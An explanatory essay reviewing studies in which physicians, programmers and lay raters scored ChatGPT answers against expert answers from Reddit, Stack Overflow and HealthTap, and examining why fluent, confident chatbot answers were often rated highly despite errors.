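# When people rate chatbot answers above expert answers that are more accurate

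## What was compared, and three ways to read the results

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers in medicine, programming and other fields have asked people to rate chatbot and human expert answers to the same kind of question. The experts have included physicians, experienced programmers, therapists and lawyers. Some raters are professionals themselves, and others are lay raters, meaning people without professional training in the subject. Raters have often judged the chatbot answers to be as good as the expert answers or better, in some cases when the chatbot answers contained errors, and researchers disagree about why.

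A question from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, illustrates the difficulty raters face. A beginner had written a C++ program that stores ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9, and lets the user replace one by typing its position and a new value. The program was supposed to quit if the position was out of range, but it crashed instead. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) print a human answer to this question alongside ChatGPT's.

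The human answer is short and plain. The writer traced the error to the first of the program's two checks, which lets the program store the new value if the position is at least zero *or* below ten. Every number meets that condition. The writer changed "or" to "and", explained that the program had been writing outside the space reserved for its ten numbers, and added that beginners often confuse the two operators.

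ChatGPT's answer wrongly places the fault in the second check, where the program quits if the position is below zero or at least ten. The recommended fix, supplied with revised code, is the same change from "or" to "and" in that check. The answer ends with the statement that the program will now quit only if the position is both below zero and at least ten, "which is not possible". That is correct, so the change disables the exit, and the cause of the crash remains.

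Both answers name a faulty line, give a reason, and make the same change of operator. ChatGPT's is laid out more fully, with a diagnosis, a worked case, code and a closing explanation. Anyone who traces the conditions by hand, or runs each version and types in 50, will soon find that one repair fails. A rater who does neither can judge only by the prose, and the wrong answer sounds at least as confident as the right one.

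### Where the questions and answers came from

Most of the argument relies on three studies. In each, the researchers collected questions that people had already posted online and the replies that experts had given at the time, then gave the same questions to a language model.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can ask or answer a medical question there, but moderators verify the credentials of those who answer as health professionals. The researchers kept only exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had replied, and in December they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session. Kabir and colleagues sampled 517 Stack Overflow questions, balanced by popularity, age and type, and had programmers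 rate answers to eight of them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine platform with a forum where registered physicians answer questions. Its AI answers came from GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT.

These models are now several generations old. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports a similar, more recent comparison on Reddit health questions, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

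Found answers are appealing because they are real replies to real people and cost nothing to collect. But the physicians and programmers who wrote them were each answering one person's question, and didn't know that a panel would later grade their answers against a chatbot's.

### How raters give their verdicts

In a blind rating, the rater does not know who or what wrote an answer. Ayers and colleagues put each pair of answers in random order, labeled them response 1 and response 2, and removed phrases that revealed the source, such as the chatbot saying it was an artificial intelligence. Kabir and colleagues gave all answers the same font and code formatting.

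Hiding the source of the answers matters because knowing it changes the marks. In a side experiment by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from the model rated them significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers. (A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.) Among other physicians, who did not know the source, the accuracy marks for the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

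Raters can sometimes identify the source even when it is withheld. Kabir and colleagues asked their raters to guess which answer was ChatGPT's, and the raters were right about 81% of the time. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on questions about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. The lay raters on the HealthTap material did no better than chance. Even under a blind procedure, a rater who recognises the chatbot's answer can be influenced by their existing opinion of chatbots.

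Some studies ask raters for a pairwise preference, which is a choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Ayers and colleagues asked their raters "which response was better", and the programmers in the Stack Overflow study also had to pick one answer from each pair. These choices are easy to make and count, but the total doesn't show how much better raters thought the chosen answers were.

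Rating scales record how strongly a rater agrees with a statement or how highly they grade a response. On a Likert scale, the rater marks agreement with a statement, such as that a response is trustworthy, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Shekar and colleagues used such scales for trustworthiness and completeness, and a yes-or-no question for whether the response was valid. Ayers and colleagues used grades from "very poor" to "very good" for the quality of information and a similar scale for empathy, then converted both to scores from 1 to 5.

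Raters' overall preferences can disagree with their scores for specific qualities, even when the same people rate the same answers. One person on r/AskDocs had run into a metal bar and asked whether they should see a doctor for the resulting headache and sore neck. All three clinicians who judged that exchange preferred ChatGPT's answer, but on average they scored the physician's answer higher for quality of information, 4.67 against 4.33. ChatGPT scored much higher for empathy, 4.67 against 2.33, which may have decided their choice. On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three clinicians preferred the physician's answer, although ChatGPT's had slightly higher averages for both quality and empathy. The percentage of cases in which raters preferred one side therefore doesn't measure how often that side gave better information.

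Shekar and colleagues showed each lay rater ten questions with one answer to each, then compared doctors and model by the average ratings for each group of answers. "Preferred" describes the result only loosely, because raters never chose between two answers to the same question.

### Accuracy and perceived quality

Every rating on these forms is a measure of perceived quality, meaning how good, valid or trustworthy the answer seems to the rater. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct, as established by a check separate from these ratings. The C++ example shows how much the two can differ. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes the same gap in diagnosis, where a persuasive explanation made lay people more likely to trust an AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right.

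To check accuracy separately, Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours comparing ChatGPT's 517 answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They counted an answer as correct only if they found no factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error in it. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians mark each model answer as accurate, maybe accurate or not accurate, and used the combined marks to sort the answers into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy group. An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group if most of its marks were "maybe accurate", so that group covers doubtful answers as well as false ones. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter, given the side experiment on blinding.

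Ayers and colleagues did not check accuracy separately, but treated it as one part of quality. They acknowledge that their raters did not specifically assess the answers for accuracy or fabricated information. The raters were clinicians, so their opinions of medical answers are better evidence of accuracy than lay raters' would be, but they are still opinions formed from reading the answers.

The distinction also matters for chatbot training. In preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model to produce answers people rate highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a well-written wrong one, the training rewards both.

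### What the three studies found, and what they did not

| Study | Who rated | Separate accuracy check | Answers with the higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Licensed health professionals, who were also co-authors | No | ChatGPT's |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers, most of them students | Yes, by the researchers | The human answers, which raters preferred about 65% of the time |
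| Shekar and colleagues | Lay raters recruited online | Yes, by four physicians | High-accuracy model answers, above the doctors'; low-accuracy ones came out about level with the doctors' |

No row of the table shows laypeople preferring less accurate chatbot answers to those of experts, although the research is often summarized that way. The Reddit study had no lay raters and no separate measure of accuracy. The Stack Overflow study did measure accuracy, but its raters were programmers, and they mostly preferred the human answers. The HealthTap study comes closest, with lay raters and answers graded for accuracy, but the low-accuracy chatbot answers roughly tied with the experts' answers.

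The summary mostly comes from that tie. For example, DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that people preferred AI answers even when the guidance was incorrect. The researchers' own wording partly encouraged this reading. The abstract of the 2024 preprint describes the low-accuracy answers as performing very similarly to the doctors' answers, "if not more", and their averages were slightly higher, but not significantly. The later summary in MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* keeps only the "very similarly". A tie does not show that people preferred the low-accuracy answers, but it is still troubling because it suggests that lay raters gave doctors no credit for their expertise and barely marked the model down for doubtful answers.

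There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that people prefer chatbot answers, which leaves accuracy out. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) describes some earlier studies as finding that both physicians and consumers overwhelmingly prefer chatbot text to physicians' responses. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* is part of the evidence for consumers. It repeated the Reddit result with a large sample of online participants, who rated the chatbot's answers higher for perceived quality, empathy and trust.

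### Three readings

One reading is that raters marked the chatbot answers higher because those answers were better, giving askers more of what they needed. Another is that the chatbot answers were fluent and looked complete, so raters marked them higher without noticing their errors. A third is that the comparisons were unfair because they matched a model's full-length answers with replies that experts had written quickly and for a different purpose.

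Each of the three readings has defenders. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, which announced the Reddit study, quotes the nurse practitioner Jessica Kelley, a co-author and rater, who credited ChatGPT with "nuanced and accurate information" that often covered more of the patient's question. Kabir and colleagues, who interviewed their programmers afterwards, attributed the appeal of wrong answers to comprehensiveness (addressing every part of the question and giving a complete solution) and articulate style (grammatical, well-structured, polite and confident wording, whatever the content). PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* raises the complaint about fairness, noting that doctors on a forum contribute voluntarily and probably aim to be useful, which is a lower standard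 than giving the best answer they can. The Reddit team had anticipated a similar objection and replied that the forum exchanges resembled what they saw in their own clinical work.

The three readings are compatible, and one collection of answers can include examples that fit each of them. Shekar and colleagues print several exchanges from HealthTap. In one, a person asks how to diagnose occipital neuralgia, a nerve condition that causes headaches. The doctor repeats the question and advises seeing a primary care physician or a neurologist. GPT-3's answer lists the examination and tests involved, and looks like the better one. Another person asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and names the treatment, a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is a single smooth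 sentence stating that the surgery might help but is not guaranteed to, which is misleading if the doctor is right. In a third exchange, a football player asks how to tape his fingers. GPT-3's answer is easy to follow, while the doctor's is full of typing errors, but only the doctor warns him that rolled-up tape can tighten and cut off the circulation.

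## The case that the chatbot gave better answers: ChatGPT against physicians on Reddit

The best-known evidence that chatbot answers were rated higher because they were better comes from the Reddit study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023. Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could help doctors with their messages. Patients had sent 1.6 times as many electronic messages since the COVID-19 pandemic began, each message added 2.3 minutes of work in the patient's record, and 62% of physicians reported at least one symptom of burnout. ChatGPT did not meet the privacy rules of US health law, so the researchers could not use messages that patients had sent to their own doctors. Instead, they used public questions and physicians' replies from r/AskDocs.

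### The ratings

The researchers drew the 195 exchanges at random. Each consisted of one person's question and a physician's first reply. The chatbot was the original ChatGPT, which ran on the GPT-3.5 model. The raters were four physicians and a nurse practitioner. Three of the five judged each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of these.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
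|---|---|---|
| Average quality of information (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers rated good or very good | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers rated less than acceptable | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

On the quality scale, 3 stands for "acceptable" and 4 for "good", so the average ChatGPT answer was good and the average physician answer was a little better than acceptable. Of the physicians' 195 answers, 53 fell below acceptable, compared with 5 of ChatGPT's. Only 9 of the physicians' answers counted as empathetic.

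Chance does not explain gaps this large. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a 55% to 45% split, and they put the margin of error on the 78.6% at three to four points. That margin is slightly too narrow, because the three verdicts on each exchange are not independent. But even if the three raters had always agreed, it would be only about six points.

### A swallowed toothpick

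Ayers and colleagues summarize six of the exchanges. In the first, a person who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying.

The physician replied, without expressing sympathy, that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve. The physician added that many people swallow toothpicks and even razor blades without trouble, but that anyone who then gets a stomachache should go to an emergency room and mention the toothpick.

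ChatGPT's answer begins by saying that the worry is natural but serious harm is highly unlikely. It explains that wood is not poisonous, and that although a toothpick can stick in the throat or puncture the digestive tract, a dull, cooked one only 2 cm long is unlikely to cause injury. It lists abdominal pain, difficulty swallowing and vomiting as reasons to contact a health care provider. It says it is "safe to assume" that the toothpick has passed through the digestive system if the person has no symptoms.

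All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer. On average, they gave it 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, and gave the physician's answer 3.33 and 2.00. The 4.67 means that two raters chose "very good" for quality and the third chose "good".

However, the statement about symptoms is doubtful. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, singled it out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* and judged the physician's answer more accurate. Medical case reports support him. *Toothpick ingestion complicated by cecal perforation* summarizes 136 published cases, in which symptoms took seven days on average to appear, so feeling well on the first day reveals very little about where the toothpick is. *Needle in a Radiologic Haystack* describes a 25-year-old man with a toothpick that had perforated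 his duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, even though he had no pain and his X-rays and CT scan showed nothing.

Unlike ChatGPT, the physician advised mentioning the toothpick. The same 136 cases show why this advice was useful. Only 46% of the patients knew they had swallowed a toothpick, and CT scans detected it less than half the time. A doctor who hears about the toothpick knows what to look for.

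None of this makes ChatGPT's answer dangerous on the whole. Toothpicks perforated the gut in about 80% of the published cases, but doctors tend to publish the cases that go wrong. *Endoscopic removal of a toothpick perforating the sigmoid colon* cites two older reviews in which 75% to 80% of swallowed objects of all kinds passed without intervention, although thin, sharp objects carry a higher risk. The toothpick in the Reddit question was also short and blunt, whereas the usual kind is about 6 cm long with sharpened ends, according to *Ingested toothpick retrieved through a lumbar approach*. The person who swallowed it probably came to no harm, as both answers predicted.

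The raters nevertheless gave nearly the highest possible grade to an answer that contained an unsafe inference. They may have missed the inference, or they may have noticed it and thought it minor beside the rest of the advice. The rating form had no question that would show which happened.

### Why the ratings might be right

The raters were qualified to judge medical advice, and some of the printed exchanges make their preference easy to understand. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that the person would probably be fine, recommended flushing the eye, and gave Poison Control's phone number. ChatGPT also recommended rinsing, but explained how to do it, with a gentle stream from the inner corner to the outer for at least 15 minutes. It listed the symptoms that need a doctor and said that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred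 ChatGPT's answer. It is better in the sense that a frightened person can do more with it, whatever one thinks of its tone.

Tone may also have practical value. Ayers and colleagues suggest that quick, empathetic replies could spare patients unnecessary visits and help them keep taking their medicines. Their study followed no patients, so they present this as a possibility for clinical trials to examine.

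The researchers proposed that ChatGPT draft replies for physicians or support staff to correct and send, which also makes its errors less of a problem. A busy physician can supply a missing fact in a few words, but may not have time to write 200 words of instructions and reassurance. Aaron Goodman, one of the five raters, told the Qualcomm Institute that he would like to use ChatGPT for his own inbox.

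Lay raters in a later study rated ChatGPT's answers above the physicians', as the clinicians had. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, 1,454 American adults each read one of 65 questions that Ayers and colleagues had used, along with one answer, and rated the answer as if they were the patient. The researchers varied the source label, so some participants believed a chatbot had written a physician's answer, or the reverse. When labeled as a physician's, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.19 for quality and the physicians' answers 3.22. When labeled as a chatbot's, they averaged 3.94 and 3.10. Opinions about chatbots therefore changed the scores slightly but did not produce ChatGPT's lead.

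Still, the chatbot did not always cover more of the question. The same study includes an exchange with a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowing of the aorta, the main artery from the heart. The person had read that people who miss treatment in infancy live to 35 on average, and asked whether there was reason for optimism. The physician explained at length that the figure describes people who never receive treatment, and that this patient's prospects were good. ChatGPT defined the condition, mentioned surgery, and said that the outlook depends on many factors, but did not mention the figure of 35 that had frightened the person.

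### Who gave the ratings, and what they rated

All five raters co-wrote the paper. JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, a review of the study for clinicians, objects that this "introduces clear bias" even with a blind procedure, and Ayers and colleagues list it as a limitation. Blinding would remove most of the problem if it worked, but Davenport doubted that it did, because ChatGPT's answers were four times as long and had a recognizable style. The researchers did not report asking the raters to guess the source, so we can't know how often they could tell.

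This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because lay raters with no stake in the project, including some who were misled about the source, also ranked ChatGPT's answers first. But they could not judge whether the answers were medically sound, which was the reason for using clinicians.

It is also unclear what the clinicians' grades for quality of information measured. The researchers had not piloted or validated the scale. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that asking which response is better is "rather vague". Researchers in her field usually ask separate questions about fluency, meaning and informativeness. She added that a physician writing in a second language could lose marks for quality and even for empathy.

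The grades for quality and empathy seem to have overlapped. Their correlation was 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The overlap could be because physicians who took trouble over a reply were both more informative and kinder, or because a warm reply led the raters to think better of its information.

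Ayers and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores, a method they describe as suitable where there is no "ground truth", and they compare it to judging figure skating and grant applications. The comparison works well for bedside manner but less well for medical information, some of which is true or false. For example, a lack of symptoms either shows that a toothpick has left the body or it does not. Averaging evens out the quirks of individual raters, but if all three overlook the same mistake, the average will be high despite it.

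The ratings therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's or the physicians' answers were more accurate, although the Qualcomm Institute's announcement presents the research question as whether ChatGPT can "respond accurately" to patients.

### How other physicians responded, and the authors' answers

The journal published the study with an invited commentary by Li, Kumar and Jonathan Chen. Healio's *ChatGPT offers high-quality, empathetic responses to patient messages* (2023) reports their view that medicine is "much more than just processing information", and their hope that AI would take over laborious tasks and leave physicians more time for patients, which is compatible with the study's proposal. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Chen was more worried about accuracy. He argued that a doctor who is unsure will admit it and offer a best guess, whereas ChatGPT "just makes stuff up as it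 goes" and sounds confident throughout. He called for much more rigorous evaluation and for research on how the use of such systems affects patients and clinicians.

In a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) pointed out that the physicians had written in the usual style of a social network, while nobody had instructed the chatbot to do the same. They also argued that a chatbot can imitate empathetic wording without understanding anyone's feelings. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on which answer was better for the person who asked, because a reply can calm someone down or explain how to rinse an eye even if the chatbot feels no concern.

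Ayers and colleagues answered several of these objections. On length, they reported that ChatGPT kept a smaller lead over the longest physician replies. On accuracy, they argued that it counted toward each quality grade. This defense is weaker because a rater can take accuracy into account and still give a high grade to an answer with a mistake in it, as with the toothpick. They said a person should check a chatbot's text for false or fabricated information before a patient reads it, and they called for randomized trials in clinics.

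How well that safeguard works depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how hard they are to find. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to questions about medicines, did have evaluators check for factual errors. They found wrong information in three to eight times as many of ChatGPT's answers as of the physicians'. The paper concluded that a physician editing such drafts would have to search actively for mistakes, which in some cases could take longer than writing the reply. Its questions came from health professionals and concerned complex drug treatments, so the error rate on ordinary patients' questions could be much lower. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that people who check a system that is usually right may stop checking carefully. He suggested testing their vigilance by mixing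 in deliberately wrong drafts.

### The same comparison with cancer questions

A year later, a team of cancer specialists repeated the comparison with two improvements: they tried to match the length of the answers, and they asked about accuracy by name. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs, each with a verified physician's reply. They put the questions to GPT-3.5, its successor GPT-4, and Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, and instructed all three to keep to the physicians' average length of 125 words. Six physicians in oncology and palliative care then rated the answers blind, with three ratings for each answer. These are the averages on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

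| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |

The chatbots scored higher than the physicians on every rating, and every difference was statistically significant except the one for GPT-3.5's accuracy. GPT-3.5, the same model as in the 2023 study, led the physicians in overall quality by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.87 in that study. The word limit is a likely reason for the smaller lead, but the questions, physicians and raters were also different. Claude, which had the highest overall score, often exceeded the limit, and the authors acknowledge that this could have affected the comparison.

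All three chatbots led the physicians by more in completeness than in accuracy. This fits the view that the physicians lost more marks for omissions than for errors.

However, the accuracy scores are still ratings. Chen and colleagues did not report checking the answers against guidelines or any other reference, so a fluent error could raise the accuracy score as well as the overall one. Their six raters were co-authors and did not necessarily rate questions from their own branch of oncology. Chen and colleagues hoped that chatbots could provide empathetic templates, which physicians would then "edit for medical accuracy".

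Chen and colleagues compared the ratings for one quality, readability, with a separate measure. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of American schooling a text requires. It gave the physicians' replies a grade of about 10, GPT-4's about 11 and GPT-3.5's about 12, so the physicians' replies were the easiest to read by this measure. The raters nevertheless scored them as the least readable. Chen and colleagues suspect that irregular grammar, spelling mistakes and an informal tone were partly responsible. The formula does not measure these and is only a crude guide to clarity, so the raters were not necessarily wrong.

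A later study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, used simulated messages from cancer patients instead of forum posts. A panel of medical reviewers judged a chatbot comparable to physicians in accuracy and safety for educating patients, and often more comprehensive. This is more evidence that clinicians think well of such answers, but it too relies on a panel's judgment.

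The Reddit and cancer studies tested models that their makers replaced long ago, so as tests of chatbots they are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models may make fewer mistakes like the one about the toothpick, but we couldn't tell from ratings of this kind.

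## The case that good writing hides errors: ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's moderators banned all ChatGPT answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release, because they had so much trouble telling good ones from bad. They had this trouble even though readers can run code to see whether it works, which ought to make programming answers easier to check than medical ones. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current text of the ban, explains that the answers were often wrong but "typically look like the answers might be good", and that they took almost no effort to produce. People who were unable or unwilling to check the answers posted thousands of them. Someone who knew the subject well often had to read an answer closely to recognize that it was bad, and the volunteers doing this could not keep up.

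The moderators who were on the site that weekend imposed the ban as a stopgap. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* described it as a way to slow the flow of ChatGPT answers. The ban later became permanent, and it also forbids using AI to reword an answer. Moderators can penalize a user for posting AI text even if the post would otherwise be acceptable. Because the rule depends on where an answer came from and not on whether it is right, moderators don't have to do the checking that had overwhelmed them.

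*Unraveling the Impact*, which studied the ban's effects by comparing Stack Overflow with the Reddit forum AskProgramming, found that answers on Stack Overflow received more upvotes after the ban. The study took this as a sign that users thought the answers were better, but upvotes measure perceived quality, so they can't show that the answers were more accurate. Users also posted fewer questions and answers after the ban. Traffic has since declined sharply, probably because programmers now ask AI assistants inside their editing software, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The article also reports that the site's parent network has begun to try out AI answers.

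The moderators had claimed that ChatGPT was often wrong and that its wrong answers looked right, but they published no counts. Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University set out to measure both problems.

### How often ChatGPT was wrong

The 517 answers came from GPT-3.5, as in the Reddit study. Before labeling them, the researchers had to agree on what counted as an error. Their agreement was initially 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed the disputed cases and sharpened their definitions, it rose to 0.83 on 20 new answers. Two of the researchers then divided up the remaining answers, so most answers were labeled by only one of the two.

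The study found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose, but 65% were comprehensive. Since only 48% were free of errors, at least 17% must have been comprehensive and still contained errors.

The researchers sorted the errors into four types:

| Type of error | Share of the wrong answers | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Misunderstood the question |
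| Factual | 36% | Stated something untrue, for example that a function solves a problem when it does not |
| Code | 28% | Gave code that fails or does not produce the desired result |
| Terminology | 12% | Used a wrong term, or a correct term wrongly |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers had several types of error.

In one example of a conceptual error, a person asked how to use "public" and "private", two keywords that control which parts of a program can reach a piece of data. ChatGPT responded with the benefits of encapsulation, the design principle behind those keywords. Every sentence in an answer like this can be true, so a reader who checks only the facts can miss that it doesn't answer the question.

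Errors in code could be just as hard to notice. Of these, 48% were faults of logic, as in the C++ program that crashed, and another 39% came from misusing existing functions or libraries or calling invented ones. ChatGPT rarely made syntax errors (2% of the errors in code), the programming equivalent of bad grammar, which a computer usually rejects at once.

Errors can be harder to notice in a wordy answer. For example, someone asked which of three tests is the best way to check whether a variable has been defined in the programming language JavaScript. The human answer names one test and shows it in use. ChatGPT's answer gives the advantages and drawbacks of all three, then adds general advice.

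Kabir and colleagues print this exchange to illustrate verbosity, but ChatGPT's answer also contains a mistake. The first test is false for zero, for empty text and for a variable with no value, but the answer lists all of these as cases where it is true. The sentence just before correctly excludes zero, so an attentive reader could catch the contradiction without running the code. But the mistake is easy to miss in a well-organized survey of options, and someone who believed it would misjudge what their program does.

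The 52% figure includes any answer with even one wrong term, so many of the answers marked incorrect may still have been useful. The researchers did not code the human answers for errors in the same way, so we have no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's accuracy also varied with a question's popularity and age. It correctly answered 55% of the most viewed questions and 42% of the least viewed. For questions posted before its release the figure was 53%, and for newer ones 42%. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which would have contained more about popular and older topics. In some cases it may have contained the accepted answer.

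The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. This result does not measure GPT-4's overall accuracy, because the sample left out the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

### The tone of the answers

Kabir and colleagues compared the style of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of the human answers to the same questions, using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in psychological categories. For instance, "danger" and "doubt" count as words about risk. For each category, the researchers subtracted the human frequency from ChatGPT's and divided by the human frequency, so a value of 0.5 would mean that ChatGPT used such words 50% more often.

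ChatGPT's answers used more analytic and more confident language than the human answers, expressed less negative emotion, and mentioned risk less often. In the C++ answer, for example, ChatGPT says without hedging that the program's second check "will always be executed", and it bases its fix on that diagnosis.

A second program, which the researchers had trained on Stack Overflow posts, classified the sentiment of each whole answer. It rated about 85% of ChatGPT's answers as positive, compared with 73% of the human ones. Only 2 ChatGPT answers and 21 human answers were negative, so most of the difference came from human answers with a neutral tone.

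Nobody had checked most of these 2,000 answers for errors, so the counts describe ChatGPT's usual style, not the style of its wrong answers in particular. Still, when a human expert is unsure, phrases like "I doubt" or "this could break" can warn the reader to look more closely. An answer with few such phrases gives the reader less reason to check, whether it is right or wrong.

ChatGPT's answers were only about a quarter longer than the human answers, averaging 266 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 214. In the Reddit study, ChatGPT's answers were four times as long as the physicians'. Length is therefore a weaker explanation for anything the programmers liked about ChatGPT than for the clinicians' ratings.

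### What the programmers preferred

For the user study, the researchers recruited 12 programmers by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience, and eight described themselves as proficient. The researchers drew eight questions at random from the 517. ChatGPT had answered five of these incorrectly and three correctly.

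Each programmer worked for 20 minutes. For every question, they rated the two answers one at a time on four qualities, then chose the one they preferred. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not visit Stack Overflow or use ChatGPT, since either would have revealed the source. The researchers let them skip unfamiliar topics and encouraged them to value care over speed. The programmers completed 56 of a possible 96 pairs, at a little over four minutes per pair.

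The programmers preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82%. Their average ratings, out of 5, point the same way:

| | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The differences in correctness, usefulness and conciseness are statistically significant, but the difference in comprehensiveness is not. The programmers detected much of what was wrong with ChatGPT's answers, but they failed to identify 39.34% of the wrong answers as wrong.

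This is a high rate for people who could use search engines, read documentation and run the code, and who knew that their task was to assess correctness, though they were also working quickly. A programmer working on their own project might check less, because nobody has asked them to, or more, because they will soon find out whether the program runs.

The size of the preference for human answers is uncertain. If all 56 choices had been independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points in either direction. But each programmer made several choices and each question came up several times, so the true margin is wider. A different dozen programmers, given eight different questions, could have chosen human and ChatGPT answers equally often.

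Familiarity may also have helped the human answers. Nine of the programmers used Stack Overflow very often or all the time, while three used ChatGPT very often and four had never used it. They could usually tell which answers came from ChatGPT, most of them by the language and many by the length. If they already trusted Stack Overflow more, the 34.82% could understate the appeal of ChatGPT's writing.

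### Were wrong answers more attractive than right ones?

Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77.27% were wrong. Kabir and colleagues present this as a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the programmers were drawn to errors, because five out of eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong. If the programmers had chosen by tossing a coin, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would still have been wrong.

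A fairer comparison takes into account how often the programmers saw each kind of answer. Suppose that the 56 rated pairs kept the original mix of five wrong ChatGPT answers to three right ones. Then 35 pairs contained a wrong answer from ChatGPT and 21 a right one. The programmers preferred ChatGPT in 34.82% of the 56 pairs, which is 19.5. Of those, 77.27%, or about 15.1, were wrong, and the other 4.4 were right. The rates are then:

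- when ChatGPT was wrong, 15.1 out of 35, or about 43%
- when ChatGPT was right, 4.4 out of 21, or about 21%

On these figures, the programmers chose ChatGPT's answer twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If good writing only hid the errors, they would have chosen wrong and right answers about equally often. It is hard to see why an error would make an answer more attractive, so the difference more likely comes from the particular questions. ChatGPT gave only three right answers, and an unusually good human answer to one or two of those questions would be enough to make the programmers choose ChatGPT's right answers less often.

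The assumption that 35 of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer is also doubtful. The programmers could skip questions and ran out of time before finishing, so they may have rated some questions much more often than others. If 43 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, the programmers would have chosen ChatGPT about 35% of the time whether its answer was right or wrong. There could have been 43, because 12 programmers and five such questions could produce up to 60 pairs.

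The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of answers from the 56 pairs. A preference rate of 34.82% would mean 19.5 preferred answers. The 77.27% figure requires a group of at least 22 (17 out of 22), but 22 out of 56 is 39%, not 34.82%. The miss rate of 39.34% requires at least 61 judgments (24 out of 61), but there were only 56 pairs. Kabir and colleagues may have averaged each participant's percentage instead of pooling the choices, or split undecided verdicts between the two sides.

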